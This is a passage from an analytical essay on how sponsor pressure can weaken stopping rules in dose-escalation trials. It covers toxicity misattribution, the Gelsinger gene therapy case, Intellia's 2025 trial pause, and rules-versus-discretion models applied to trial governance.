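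The placebo results show doctors blaming the drug too often, which would make a dose escalation trial more cautious. A sponsor that wants to escalate would benefit from the opposite error, blaming the disease for harm that the drug caused. Eaton, Iasonos and colleagues (2016), in *Toxicity attribution in phase I trials*, looked for this error in 38 trials with 1,156 patients and 11,909 adverse events. If it were common, events that doctors called "unrelated" should have become more frequent at higher doses. Eaton and colleagues found no clear increase, while events called "related" rose strongly with the dose.

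This is the best evidence that investigators don't routinely explain away drug toxicity. The evidence is weaker for severe events, where the p-value for an increase was 0.09, so a modest effect remains possible. Sharma and Ratain (2015) note in *Taking a Measured Approach to Toxicity Data* that the US National Cancer Institute sponsored all 38 trials, so the result may not apply to trials run by drug companies.

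None of these studies compares attribution in industry and academic trials. Researchers could repeat Eaton and colleagues' analysis on company trials to see whether severe events labelled "unrelated" become more common as the dose rises. Academic trials would be an imperfect standard, because their investigators can also want to continue and their protocols often give little guidance. Of the 30 academic protocols for critically ill patients, 16 addressed attribution, mostly by telling investigators to use their best judgment. Only one trial had an independent board decide attribution.

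### What misattribution does to the count

Suppose 40% of patients at some dose would have a DLT. A 3+3 team that counts every one of them has a 31% chance of escalating. If investigators blame the disease for 30% of the DLTs, the rate that enters the count falls to $0.4 \times 0.7 = 0.28$. The escalation formula for the 3+3 design then gives

$$0.72^3 + 3(0.28)(0.72)^5 = 0.54$$

| Share of DLTs that investigators blame on the disease | DLT rate in the count | Chance that the team escalates |
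| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 40% | 31% |
| 10% | 36% | 38% |
| 20% | 32% | 45% |
| 30% | 28% | 54% |
| 50% | 20% | 71% |

The team obeys the 3+3 rule in every row. If the next dose has a true DLT rate of 50%, a 30% misattribution rate also raises the chance of escalating past both doses from 5% to 21%. Patients may gain little from the higher dose. *Is more better?*, an analysis of 115 papers on early cancer trials, found broad evidence that toxicity rises with dose but very little evidence that the chance of a response does.

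This calculation assumes that investigators make mistakes at random, but far fewer mistakes are enough if they happen when the decision is close. At a true rate of 40%, the team has a 19% chance of finding one DLT in the first three patients and one in the next three. The rule then requires it to stop, but if someone reclassifies either DLT, the count becomes one in six and the team escalates. A team that did this every time, and made no other mistakes, would escalate 50% of the time while misattributing only 11% of the DLTs at that dose. An auditor who looked only at the overall error rate might not notice the problem.

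Investigators can also err in the other direction, blaming the drug for events the cancer caused, and this can hold back a good drug. Suppose 10% of patients have a DLT, 15% independently have a severe event caused by their cancer, and investigators count these as DLTs too. The counted rate rises to 23.5%, and the chance of escalating falls from 91% to 63%. A sponsor that challenges a doubtful attribution may therefore be right, and its challenge may help future patients.

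Iasonos, Gounder and colleagues (2012) simulated both kinds of error in *The impact of non-drug-related toxicities* and found that the CRM kept its advantage over the 3+3 design. When 15% of events with other causes counted as DLTs, the CRM recommended a dose within two levels of the true MTD 68% of the time, compared with 17% for the 3+3. They attribute the difference to the CRM's use of data from all patients, which reduces the influence of any one mistake.

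They also found that the 3+3 design became more accurate when investigators attributed 30% of DLTs to other causes. This is probably because the 3+3 often selects too low a dose, and missing some DLTs partly offsets that error. The improved accuracy does not protect patients treated at a dose that is too toxic.

A CRM can't correct a bias that affects all its data, either. If the target is 30% and investigators consistently miss 30% of DLTs, the model will tend towards a dose where the counted rate is 30%. The true rate at that dose is $0.30/0.70$, or 43%. Adding patients would make the estimate more precise but wouldn't remove the bias.

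### Whose opinion on the cause prevails

EU and US rules differ on what happens when a sponsor and an investigator disagree about causality. Under the EU's Clinical Trials Regulation of 2014, the sponsor may not downgrade the investigator's causality assessment. If the sponsor disagrees, it must include both opinions in its report to the regulator. Under the US safety-reporting rule of 2010, investigators also assess causality, but the sponsor must urgently report a serious, unexpected event only if the sponsor itself concludes that the evidence suggests the drug caused it.

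A good argument for the American approach is that a sponsor can compare cases from every site, while an investigator may have seen only one. If sponsors reported every event that an investigator thought might be related, important warnings could get lost among false alarms. But the sponsor stands to lose if the drug turns out to be responsible. The European rule addresses this conflict of interest by keeping the investigator's opinion on record while letting the sponsor argue against it.

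Both rules concern safety reports to regulators, and neither determines what counts as a DLT. In a European trial, the sponsor could report an investigator's opinion that the drug possibly caused an event, and a committee that includes sponsor staff could still decide that the event was not a DLT. The European rule would at least leave two conflicting documents, and an inspector could ask why they differ. *Improving attribution of adverse events in oncology clinical trials* calls for US and European regulators to align their recommendations on causality. A common rule for recording disagreements about DLTs would also be useful.

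### Who counts as a participant

Teams often replace a patient who leaves before the observation window closes. This is reasonable if the patient moved to another city, but much less so if the patient felt too ill to continue.

*Phase I Dose-Escalation Trial of an Innovative Chemotherapy Regimen* (Bellio, Bertaut and colleagues, 2021) describes a difficult case from a 3+3 trial in bowel cancer run by a French cancer centre. A 63-year-old woman had severe diarrhoea, which the team attributed to the trial regimen and classed as a serious adverse event. It was not a DLT because it lasted less than three days with treatment. She then withdrew her consent and missed the second cycle, so she was not evaluable. The team based its decisions on the other 12 patients.

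Among those 12, one of six patients had a DLT at 70 mg/m² of irinotecan, and two of six had one at 90 mg/m². The team recommended 70 mg/m². If the woman took 90 mg/m², counting her reaction would not have changed the recommendation, because the team had rejected that dose anyway. If she took 70 mg/m², counting it would have meant DLTs in two of seven patients at the recommended dose, and the recommendation would have looked much less well supported.

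One patient's side effect made her leave the trial but did not count as a DLT, because the protocol excluded diarrhoea that resolved with treatment. There is no sign that anyone acted improperly. A safety board had to approve escalation, and the published report describes the case openly.

A more careful definition can prevent this. In *Carboplatin, gemcitabine, and mifepristone for advanced breast and recurrent/persistent epithelial ovarian cancer*, the team replaced patients who missed too many doses only if toxicity was not the reason. It also counted a DLT whenever toxicity led to a reduced, delayed or omitted dose during the first cycle or on the first day of the second. Under this rule, the woman's missed cycle would probably have counted as a DLT.

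Replacing patients who have DLTs also raises the chance of escalating. Suppose the true DLT rate at a dose is 40% and the team replaces 30% of the patients who have DLTs. Out of every 100 patients, 28 have a DLT that counts, 12 have a DLT but are replaced, and 60 have none. The rate among evaluable patients is 28 in 88, or 32%, and the chance of escalating is 46%. This is lower than the 54% from misattribution because each replacement may also have a DLT.

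### How long to watch

The observation windows in the trials that Le Tourneau and colleagues reviewed ranged from 7 to 56 days, with a median of 28. Postel-Vinay (2015) argues in *Redefining Dose-Limiting Toxicity* that the traditional definition, which covers only the first cycle of treatment, doesn't suit the side effects of newer targeted drugs.

A short DLT window can miss most severe side effects. In one comparison of early cancer trials over six cycles, about 60% of patients' first grade 3 side effects came after the first cycle, for both chemotherapy and targeted drugs. If 40% of patients at a dose will eventually have a severe side effect, and 60% of those patients have it after the window closes, only 16% of all patients at that dose have one that counts as a DLT, and a 3+3 trial has a 79% chance of escalating.

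The sponsor has an honest reason to prefer a short window. Extending it from 28 to 56 days adds four weeks to every decision, or about seven months to a trial with eight cohorts, while patients with advanced cancer wait for a place. *Defining dose-limiting toxicity for phase 1 trials of molecularly targeted agents* (Paoletti, Le Tourneau and colleagues, 2014) reports a survey in which most experts favoured a longer window and wanted some moderate side effects to count as DLTs. The experts didn't agree on a new definition, so a regulator has no standard for judging a sponsor's window too short.

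### Changing the rule during the trial

*Phase I study of vemurafenib in children* describes a brain tumour trial that changed its DLT definition partway through. At first, any severe drug-related side effect that did not involve the blood counted as a DLT. An amendment then excluded severe rash, diarrhoea, infection, fever and sensitivity to light if they improved within seven days of treatment. The stated reason was that experience from other trials by Genentech/Roche, the drug's manufacturer, suggested doctors could manage these problems well.

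The manufacturer probably knew more about the drug than anyone else, so ignoring its experience would have been foolish, but it also had an interest in the drug's success. A regulator judging the amendment would want to know whether any child had already had one of these reactions and, if so, whether counting it would have stopped the escalation.

The doctors at Richmond Pharmacology describe similar changes to rules for healthy volunteers. A volunteer with a moderate reaction may spend a night in hospital only because no senior doctor is available to send them home. The stay alone makes the reaction "serious", so dosing stops. The doctors suggest that admissions for logistical reasons, minor tests or non-urgent treatment should not count as "hospitalisation". Alternatively, a moderate reaction with a hospital stay could count as severe but not serious, so that one case would no longer necessarily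 stop the cohort.

Before a trial starts, it is medically sound for a sponsor to exclude logistical hospital admissions from the stopping rule, because where a volunteer spends the night is weak evidence about the drug. But if the sponsor makes the same change a week after an admission has stopped the trial, it knows exactly which case the change will exclude and has a strong reason to see that admission as logistical.

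The exemption for expected side effects works in much the same way. The Richmond doctors exempt opioid side effects such as nausea only up to a set severity, and they don't exempt confusion or breathlessness. The prostate cancer protocol exempts side effects that doctors already associate with its drugs, at any severity. Limiting how many participants may have an exempt reaction would make either protocol safer.

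Whether a change is justified depends on more than its timing. In a trial of an immune-stimulating cancer drug, the Richmond team wrote strict rules for cytokine release syndrome, a potentially life-threatening immune reaction, and looser ones for flu-like symptoms. Early human data can show that doctors cannot reliably tell mild cases of the two apart. The strict rule may then end the trial over a flu-like reaction, or the looser one may let a dangerous reaction continue. The doctors recommend replacing both with limits based on the volunteer's overall condition, and say that the regulator has approved such amendments when the data justified them.

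An amendment of this kind is easier to trust if the evidence for it comes from outside the trial, or if it fixes a fault that would matter whatever the results. The sponsor could also apply the old and new definitions to all the data so far and send both results to the regulator. If both definitions lead to the same next dose, the change has no immediate effect. If only the new definition allows escalation, the regulator will know that when it makes its decision.

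### Restarting after a halt

After a rule stops the trial, the sponsor may still have some influence over how long the stop lasts. The European Medicines Agency lets a trial restart without outside approval if it meets conditions set beforehand, so the sponsor's influence depends largely on how broadly it wrote those conditions.

If the protocol allows dosing to resume once the committee concludes that the drug did not cause the reaction, the restart depends on a judgment that the committee makes while everyone knows what the halt is costing. A condition that requires a specific finding, such as a positive test for a virus that explains the fever, leaves less room for wishful thinking. An outsider can also check a test result more easily than a committee's judgment that a reaction was "unlikely to be related".

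The Richmond template avoids the problem by requiring a substantial amendment before any restart. This also delays trials that stopped for a harmless reason, but the delay seems acceptable in trials on healthy volunteers. For patients with advanced cancer, a narrow restart condition in the original protocol may be better, provided the sponsor writes it before anyone has had a reaction.

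## What happened in trials where a stopping rule was met?

Between 1997 and 1999, a team at the University of Pennsylvania ran a dose escalation trial with a stopping rule that required the study to halt if a single participant had a grade 3 toxicity. According to the FDA, at least two participants had grade 3 toxicities and the study continued. In September 1999, Jesse Gelsinger, who was 18, received the highest dose and died four days later.

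Federal investigators spent years on the case, so the public record is unusually detailed. But no court or hearing ruled on the FDA's account, and the people it accused never admitted that it was true.

### The trial and its rule

The team was testing a gene therapy for ornithine transcarbamylase (OTC) deficiency, an inherited disorder in which the liver can't clear ammonia from the blood. They put a working copy of the OTC gene into a weakened cold virus and infused the virus into the artery that supplies the liver. As Steinbrook recounts in *The Gelsinger Case*, the investigators first planned to treat dying newborns, then chose adults with mild disease, partly because they could give better informed consent than the parents of a dying child. The participants could not expect to benefit, and in that respect were more like healthy volunteers than cancer patients.

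The protocol had six cohorts, with each dose about three times the one before. The highest dose was 600 billion viral particles per kilogram of body weight, 300 times the lowest. Wilson (2009) writes in *Lessons learned from the gene therapy trial for ornithine transcarbamylase deficiency* that this was still one-seventeenth of a dose that had caused severe liver damage in monkeys given an earlier version of the virus. James Wilson directed Penn's Institute for Human Gene Therapy, which ran the trial.

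Section 4.3 of the protocol contained two stopping rules. If two participants had grade 2 toxicities, the study would go on hold until the team, two ethics committees and the FDA had all accepted an explanation. If one participant had a toxicity of grade 3 or higher, the study would halt.

The halt could be temporary. In PBS News Hour's *Questions and Answers with Dr. Kathy Zoon* (1999), Zoon, an FDA official, said the rules required investigators to stop, call the FDA and discuss what had happened. They could then either enrol nobody else or give a very good explanation of why it was safe to continue.

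### What the FDA alleged

The FDA's *Notice of Opportunity for Hearing* (2002) is the fullest public statement of the allegations. In this letter, the agency told Wilson it was considering barring him from research with experimental drugs. It accused him of failing to stop the study after two participants developed grade 3 elevations in liver enzymes, a sign of liver injury. Under the protocol, this toxicity was a reason to stop.

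Wilson was separately accused of failing to report toxicities in five of the six cohorts to the ethics committees, although section 4.3 required these reports.

| Cohort | Toxicities the FDA listed as unreported | What section 4.3 required |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | Grade 2, more than one participant | Hold until all parties accept an explanation |
| 3 | Grade 2, more than one participant | Hold until all parties accept an explanation |
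| 4 | Grade 3, two participants | Halt |
| 5 | Grade 3, one participant | Halt |
| 6 | Grade 3, one participant | Halt |

If the list in the FDA's 2002 notice is right, the trial met one of its two stopping conditions at every dose from the second onwards. But the notice lists two participants in cohort four with grade 3 events, whereas the FDA had written in an earlier letter to Wilson that all four had them.

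The FDA also knew about some of these events while the trial was running. After one participant in cohort four had a grade 3 reaction, the agency required the team to add another participant at the same dose. The earlier letter acknowledges that the institute sent a report on cohort four's grade 3 events. The team had spoken to the FDA and received verbal permission before every previous dose increase, but according to the letter, it did neither before cohort five.

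The alleged breach is more complicated than a team hiding a toxicity, because the FDA had at least some of the data. But the protocol required the team to stop first and then persuade the FDA to let it continue, so sending a report while continuing would not have been enough.

### What the ethics committees heard

The ethics committees had much less information than the FDA. On 25 June 1998, one participant's liver enzymes reached grade 3, with one at 5.5 times the upper limit of normal and another at 7.9 times. Four days later, according to the FDA, Wilson wrote to the ethics committee at the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia that there had been no significant toxicities related to the treatment. (The letter is dated 1997, which the FDA presumes is a mistake for 1998.) He repeated this to Penn's committee in August.

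The August letter also said that 55.5% of participants had enzyme elevations below 1.5 times the upper limit within six days of the infusion. The FDA called this misleading because it omitted the participants with higher values. An accompanying table covered only the first 48 hours after each infusion, while some of the worst results came between days 4 and 8. The table listed one participant's liver reaction as grade 2, although it had reached grade 3 by day 4.

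The next annual report came in August 1999, five weeks before Gelsinger received his infusion. It allegedly understated two more reactions by listing a grade 3 liver enzyme elevation and a grade 3 fever as grade 2. The cover letter stated that no serious adverse effects had occurred and that all participants had remained well.

Part of the letter's statement may have been technically defensible, because a grade 3 blood test result that returns to normal can be severe without being "serious". Wilson still wrote in 2009 that the first five cohorts had no serious adverse events. But the stopping rule depended on the grade, so a trial could meet it repeatedly without a serious event. The letter also denied any "significant treatment-related toxicities", which is much harder to reconcile with several grade 3 reactions.

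Wilson replied that later annual reports had corrected the earlier ones. The FDA answered that a correction one year late was no use to a committee that had to decide in the meantime whether to keep raising the dose. The FDA's answer seems right to me, logically as well as under the regulations, because a dose escalation decision can't be reversed after the next cohort has taken the drug.

 

### A revised rule that the FDA never received

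The team revised the stopping section (4.3) twice during the trial, in versions dated July and November 1998, but Wilson never submitted them to the FDA. The FDA therefore did not consider them part of the approved plan and judged the trial by the older text.

The first revision came within weeks of the grade 3 reaction on 25 June, which looks bad. The FDA's notice didn't describe the changes, so they may have loosened the rule, tightened it or only clarified it. Whatever the changes were, a stopping rule doesn't effectively bind a sponsor that can change it without telling the regulator.

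Wilson later described the protocol as "a living document", with up to 54 changes in some revisions. He conceded that the team hadn't adequately documented and reported all of them, and that this had confused its own members as well as the FDA.

The team did ask permission to drop another safety requirement, that participants have an antibody level (a measure of existing immunity to the virus) below 1,280. The institute proposed the change in February 1998, and the FDA refused by telephone. About two weeks later, according to the notice, the team treated someone whose level was exactly 1,280. Wilson acknowledged that nobody should have been confused about what "less than" meant.

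### Wilson's roles and his stake in Genovo

Wilson told the FDA that he was the trial's sponsor, responsible for overseeing compliance with the protocol. The FDA replied that he was also an investigator, because he had signed the investigators' form and attended the meetings where the team discussed participants and changes to the protocol. He was therefore responsible for checking that a team he belonged to followed the stopping rule.

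James Wilson also had money at stake. In 1992 he helped found Genovo, a company with rights to market his gene therapy discoveries. Steinbrook reports that Wilson and his immediate family held 30% of the company in non-voting shares, that Penn held 3.2%, and that by 1999 Genovo was giving the institute more than $4 million a year. When another company agreed to buy Genovo in August 2000, Wilson was due to receive shares then worth about $13.5 million. Robin Fretwell Wilson (2010), in *The Death of Jesse Gelsinger*, adds that internal Penn documents implied a value of $28.5 million to $33 million for his stake when the university approved the arrangement. James Wilson maintains that he made much less than $13.5 million.

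In 1995, members of Penn's conflict of interest committee asked how Wilson could assure the university that his stake in Genovo wouldn't affect his decisions. The committee let him keep his shares without voting rights and barred him from Genovo's scientific advisory board. The trial's consent form disclosed that Wilson, Penn and Genovo all had a financial interest in a successful outcome.

None of this proves that money influenced the decision to continue. Wilson denied it at the time, and pointed out that Genovo didn't sponsor the trial and that OTC deficiency was too rare to attract much commercial interest. In 2009 he still said his main motive was to help children, but he called the concerns about his conflict of interest legitimate. He wrote that it is very hard to separate the wish for academic recognition from the prospect of financial gain, and that nobody can prove the absence of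 bias.

### The case for the team

Penn's first detailed reply was *Institute for Human Gene Therapy's Response to FDA*, published in the University of Pennsylvania Almanac in 2000. The institute admitted that it had submitted toxicity data on two participants late, in January 1999 instead of October and November 1998, and that it should have discussed the data with the FDA before proceeding. But it pointed out that the FDA had had the data for more than six months when the agency approved the move to cohort six in August 1999.

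The team's best argument is that if the FDA read the reports and still approved the highest dose, it evidently didn't think the earlier reactions ruled that dose out. But this argument doesn't cover cohort five, which the FDA says began without its permission, or show what the ethics committees were told.

A 2000 article from the Hoover Institution takes the defence further, calling the FDA's response hasty and the charges behind the suspension of the institute's other trials "unfounded or trivial" and mostly about paperwork. It argues that the accusation of reporting the earlier reactions late was misleading because the FDA had the information long before Gelsinger's death. It also claims that an FDA official pressed Wilson to apologise publicly "or else", so the apologies at a federal meeting in December 1999 may be weak evidence of guilt.

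The article is right about when the FDA had the data. But it treats the problem as a late report, when the protocol required a halt, and it doesn't explain why the team could ignore that requirement. Pressure in 1999 also doesn't easily explain what Wilson wrote ten years later. He accepted that a number of the government's allegations "had merit" and called the level of non-compliance inexcusable, though he insisted that nobody had intended to mislead. He had, however, agreed to write such an article as part of a settlement.

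In Scientific American's *Gene therapy* (2009), Wilson says the team continued because the liver reactions were "the kind of toxicity we would have expected" from animal studies, and it thought they would be manageable. This is a normal medical judgment, and many cancer protocols exempt expected side effects for the same reason. The Penn protocol instead listed liver enzyme elevations among its stopping criteria, presumably because the team expected that they might occur.

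In January 1999, Wilson told the FDA that he intended to stop enrolling people with a history of intravenous drug administration or long-term use of two epilepsy medicines. That suggests the team thought these histories had made some of the liver reactions worse. The team may have been right, but section 4.3 required it to talk with the FDA before giving anyone else the virus, and it should have made that argument then.

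Wilson blames the lapses partly on a lack of staff. Each research nurse oversaw up to three gene therapy protocols, and a quality assurance group of at most seven people covered up to seven sets of trials. He also thinks that making decisions in team meetings weakened each person's sense of responsibility. Both explanations are believable, and neither requires anyone to have acted in bad faith.

### Whether a halt would have saved Gelsinger

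Gelsinger was the second person to receive the highest dose. The first, a 19-year-old woman, had only a fever, flu-like symptoms and temporary changes in her blood tests. About 18 hours after his infusion on 13 September 1999, Gelsinger became confused and jaundiced, which had not happened to any of the 17 people before him. He had a severe immune reaction to the virus, his organs failed, and he died 98 hours after the infusion.

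A permanent halt after the first grade 3 reaction would have saved him, because he would never have received the virus. A temporary halt might not have saved him, because the FDA might well have let the team continue once it had called and explained what happened. The FDA had responded to one grade 3 reaction by asking for another participant at the same dose, and according to Penn it later approved cohort six when it already had data on two such reactions.

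Gelsinger's eligibility was a separate problem. The protocol required a blood ammonia level below 70 micromoles per litre, but his was 114 three days before the infusion and 91 the day before. The FDA concluded that he should not have been in the trial. Wilson replied that the level fluctuates in people with this disorder, that the protocol didn't specify when it had to be below 70, and that the clinicians had not considered the difference medically important. Penn said there was no evidence that his ammonia level caused his death. Even if that is true, the entry criterion as the FDA read it would have kept him out of the trial.

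A stopping rule makes investigators pause and review a trial when the drug has already done more harm than they had planned to accept. The University of Pennsylvania has always maintained that nobody could have foreseen Jesse Gelsinger's death. That may be true of the particular immune reaction, but a stopping rule doesn't depend on anyone predicting what will go wrong next.

### How the case ended

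In January 2000 the FDA suspended all clinical trials at the institute, and in March it upheld the suspension. The Daily Pennsylvanian's *FDA rips into Penn gene study* (2000) reported that the agency had rejected nearly all of the institute's responses. Wilson answered that the institute disagreed with some of the statements but would not say which, according to the newspaper's *Wilson lays out plan in response to FDA* (2000).

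Penn's president appointed a panel of outside experts to review the institute. In *Report of Independent Panel* (University of Pennsylvania Almanac, 2000), the panel declined to judge between Penn and the FDA, but advised that it may be unwise for investigators or the university to own shares connected with a clinical trial. Penn ended the institute's clinical work that May. Gelsinger's family sued in September and settled in November for an undisclosed sum.

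The FDA began proceedings to disqualify Wilson in November 2000. According to the 2002 notice, one of the FDA's centres had found his written explanations inadequate, but the agency had made "no final decision". It never made one, because a settlement ended the proceedings in February 2005.

*U.S. Settles Case of Gene Therapy Study That Ended With Teen's Death* (2005), a Justice Department announcement reprinted in the University of Pennsylvania Almanac, describes the settlement. The government alleged that the study had produced toxicities that should have ended it, and that reports to the FDA, the ethics committees and the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which helped fund the research, misrepresented the clinical findings. Penn paid $517,496, and the Children's National Medical Center in Washington, where one of the other investigators worked, paid $514,622. Wilson agreed not to sponsor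 an FDA-regulated trial for five years and to accept supervision of his clinical research. Two colleagues accepted lighter restrictions for three years. All of them denied the allegations and said their conduct was lawful.

The settlement came more than six and a half years after the first grade 3 reaction described in the notice. The institutions paid a total of about $1 million.

### A company that stopped

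Intellia Therapeutics, an American gene-editing company, announced on 27 October 2025 that it had paused dosing and enrolment in two late-stage trials, MAGNITUDE and MAGNITUDE-2. Both were testing a one-time treatment for transthyretin amyloidosis, a disease in which a misfolded protein builds up in the heart and nerves.

A participant who had received the treatment on 30 September had grade 4 liver enzyme elevations and raised bilirubin, a sign that the liver may be failing. Intellia learned of this on 24 October and said the event met the protocol's criteria for a pause. The company announced this publicly three days later, and its shares lost more than 40% of their value that day. The FDA placed a clinical hold on both trials on 29 October, and the participant died in early November. In January 2026, the FDA allowed MAGNITUDE-2 to resume with closer liver monitoring.

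Intellia halted both trials before the FDA ordered it to, which shows that a commercial sponsor can follow a stopping rule even at a very high cost to its shareholders. But the need to stop was easy to recognise. The participant was in hospital with a life-threatening reaction, and a listed company could have lost far more if it had carried on and later been found out. At Penn, the enzyme elevations went away by themselves and the investigators thought they understood them. Stopping rules are harder to follow in cases like that, where continuing looks reasonable to the people in charge.

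The MAGNITUDE trials were also not dose escalation trials. Intellia had already chosen the dose and had to decide whether to keep giving it.

### What so few cases can show

If the FDA's account is broadly right, the Pennsylvania case shows that a clear rule, two ethics committees and a regulator don't guarantee a halt. Intellia, however, halted within days. These two cases don't show how often sponsors halt when a stopping rule is met.

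Outsiders learned about the Penn trial because Gelsinger died, and journalists and federal investigators then went through the records. If he had recovered, the earlier grade 3 reactions might have stayed between the institute and the FDA. Intellia's pause became public because the company has shareholders. A university that pauses a small trial for two weeks, explains a blood test result to its regulator and resumes may never tell anyone else.

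Reporting in gene therapy trials at the time was so poor that many problems could go unnoticed. Distillations' *The Death of Jesse Gelsinger, 20 Years Later* (2019) reports that 691 volunteers had died or fallen ill in gene therapy trials in the seven years before Gelsinger's death. Researchers had promptly reported only 39 of these cases, or about 6%. Many of the volunteers were probably ill already, and a late report doesn't mean that anyone broke a stopping rule. Wilson notes that researchers were confused about what they had to report to the NIH.

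In some of the hidden cases, investigators may have acted cautiously. Steinbrook describes a trial at another academic centre that stopped in June 1999, after three of its first six participants died and a seventh became seriously ill. All of them had terminal cancer. The NIH learned of this only after Gelsinger's death, so even a trial that had stopped could be missing from the record.

The known cases can give a misleading picture of how often trials violate their stopping rules. Suppose 100 trials meet a stopping rule, 90 of them halt and 10 violate the rule by carrying on, so the true violation rate is 10%. If outsiders hear about one in ten of the halts and half of the violations, they will know of nine halts and five violations, and the rate will look like 36%. If they hear about half of the halts and one in ten of the violations, they will know of 45 halts and one violation, and the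 rate will look like 2%.

A regulator could get a much better estimate of how often trials stop after meeting a stopping criterion by taking a random sample of completed trials, checking the medical records against each protocol's criteria, and counting how many trials met a criterion and how many of those then stopped. Adding more famous cases wouldn't show how often this happens.

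## Which arrangement resists sponsor pressure best?

Penn's stopping rule was clear, but the people who had to apply it were the people who wanted to continue. A protocol can divide that power in other ways, and most trials use some version of one of these five:

- A binding rule fixes the next step for every result, and nobody in the trial may depart from it.
- Full discretion leaves the next dose to the investigators and the sponsor, within the range that the protocol allows.
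- A two-way override pairs a rule with a committee that may depart from it in either direction.
- A one-way override lets the committee stop a trial that the rule would continue, but not continue one that the rule would stop.
- An independent committee, whose members have no stake in the drug or the trial, reviews the data and either chooses the next dose or advises the sponsor.

Sponsor pressure has less effect if outsiders can see a breach and if someone with nothing to gain must consent before the trial continues. But the arrangement must also avoid needless stops, meaning stops at doses that participants could have tolerated. A rule that stopped every trial at the first dose would withstand any pressure but never find a usable dose. The last column of the table therefore shows needless stops.

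| Arrangement | Can outsiders see a breach? | Who must consent to continuing after a stop? | Needless stops |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Binding rule | Yes, if they know the sequence of doses and DLTs | The regulator, and usually the ethics committee | Those the rule itself causes |
| Full discretion | There is little to breach except the maximum dose | Nobody outside the trial | Probably few if the sponsor wants to continue |
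| Two-way override | They may see a departure, but the protocol permits it | The trial's own committee | Those the rule causes and the committee doesn't lift, plus the committee's own |
| One-way override | Yes, if the team escalates against the rule | The regulator, and usually the ethics committee | Those the rule causes, plus the committee's own |
| Independent committee | Only if they can compare its advice with what the sponsor did | Usually the sponsor, because most such committees only advise | Depends on the members and on any rule they apply |

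The binding rule does well on visibility and consent, but taken literally it would require a doctor to give the next dose even after seeing something alarming that isn't a dose-limiting toxicity, which few doctors would agree to do. A one-way override, which lets the doctor stop when the rule says to continue, removes this problem but adds needless stops.

### Why a promise to stop gets harder to keep

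Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, explain why even a well-meaning government may abandon a plan that was the best available when it was made. One of their examples is a flood plain where nobody should build houses. The government announces that it will not build dams there. If people believed this, they would build elsewhere. But they can see that once the houses exist, protecting them will be worth the cost, so they build, and the government then pays for the dams. A law against building on the plain would have avoided the expense.

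The general argument needs only two periods. People take actions $x_1$ and then $x_2$, the government chooses policies $\pi_1$ and then $\pi_2$, and everyone agrees on an objective $S(x_1, x_2, \pi_1, \pi_2)$. People look ahead, so $x_1$ depends on the policy they expect in the second period. When that period arrives, a government that simply does what is best will choose $\pi_2$ so that

$$\frac{\partial S}{\partial x_2}\frac{\partial x_2}{\partial \pi_2} + \frac{\partial S}{\partial \pi_2} = 0$$

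The best plan made at the start has to satisfy a longer condition:

$$\frac{\partial S}{\partial x_2}\frac{\partial x_2}{\partial \pi_2} + \frac{\partial S}{\partial \pi_2} + \frac{\partial x_1}{\partial \pi_2}\left[\frac{\partial S}{\partial x_1} + \frac{\partial S}{\partial x_2}\frac{\partial x_2}{\partial x_1}\right] = 0$$

The extra term is the effect of the promised policy on what people do beforehand. By the second period, people have already acted, so the government drops the term and chooses a different policy. The two conditions match only if the term is zero.

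The regulator, the ethics committee and the volunteers agree to a trial before it starts, partly because they expect it to stop if certain events occur. By the time a dose-limiting toxicity (DLT) occurs, the sponsor already has their consent. If it then decides afresh whether to stop, it has no reason to consider how much the promise to stop helped it obtain that consent.

Kydland and Prescott assume that the government wants what everyone wants and knows what its policies will do. Stokey notes in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years* (2003) that, surprisingly, the government is tempted to abandon its announced policy even in a society of identical households, with no greedy ruler and no conflicting goals. A sponsor has goals of its own, so its temptation is greater than that of the government in their model.

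The theory also assumes that people can partly predict what the government will do. This fits trials less well, because a volunteer usually knows very little about the sponsor. But regulators and ethics committees see many trials and can make such predictions. If they come to expect that sponsors will talk their way past stops, they can demand smaller dose steps or a lower maximum dose from everyone. Sponsors would then have slower trials and no benefit from their freedom. Kydland and Prescott similarly find that a government with discretion ends up with higher inflation and no less unemployment.

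A plan made in advance can still take account of new evidence. In the theory, it can specify a different action for each possible observation, as a stopping rule does. The theory offers much less guidance on evidence that nobody foresaw, which is where investigators have their best case for overriding the rule.

Kydland and Prescott conclude that rules should be simple enough for everyone to notice a deviation, and that changing them should be slow and difficult except in an emergency. They suggest that new economic policy rules might take effect only after two years. In trials, the need for simple rules favours the 3+3 design, or a model with a published chart of its decisions, and the need to make changes difficult favours requiring outside approval for amendments.

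### What a fixed standard does for both sides

*Research and the Approval Process* (Henry and Ottaviani, 2019) models two parties with different interests, whereas Kydland and Prescott model a government whose problem is its own later choices. A company pays for research on a drug, and a regulator decides whether to approve it. Both see every result and share an estimate of the probability that the drug is good. The company profits from any approval, while the regulator gains from approving a good drug and loses from approving a bad one.

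Research continues while the estimated probability that the drug is good stays between two limits. The regulator approves the drug at the upper limit, and the company gives up at the lower one. The regulator's break-even point depends on the benefit of approving a good drug and the harm of approving a bad one. If these are 1 and 3 (invented numbers), the regulator breaks even at an estimate of 75%.

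| Who controls the standard | Evidence needed for approval | When the company gives up |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The company, which makes one take-it-or-leave-it request | Least: the regulator's break-even point | Latest |
| The regulator, which commits to a standard beforehand | More | Earlier |
| The regulator, which can always ask for more research | Most | Earliest |

Both sides do better when the regulator commits to a standard beforehand than when it leaves the standard open. A company that expects endless requests for more data will abandon drugs after mildly disappointing results, and some of those drugs are good. By promising a somewhat lower standard, the regulator gets more research. But the best standard to promise rises with how promising the drug looks, so after a run of good results the regulator is tempted to break its promise and set a stricter one.

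A sponsor may gain from a binding rule, provided that the rule also binds the committee. This counts against the one-way override, which lets a committee stop a trial even when the sponsor has met every condition in the protocol. If committees used that power freely, some sponsors would not start trials.

Henry and Ottaviani also find that leaving control with the company can be best for society when research is expensive enough, because strict standards make companies give up too soon. If research cost nothing and delay did no harm, company control would let through too many bad drugs, and a committed regulator would make no errors.

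That result doesn't carry over to dose escalation, for two reasons. Research in the model costs money but injures nobody, whereas the next step of a dose escalation trial may injure a participant. In a variation where the regulator also counts the cost of research, Henry and Ottaviani find that it may do better to commit to a stricter standard, to discourage excessive testing of unpromising drugs. The model also assumes that nobody can distort the results, while a sponsor often has some influence over which events count as DLTs.

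### Letting judgment work in one direction

The Richmond Pharmacology stopping template described earlier is an example of a one-way override. A physician who thinks the template is too cautious must still follow it, because the regulator approved it to protect the participants.

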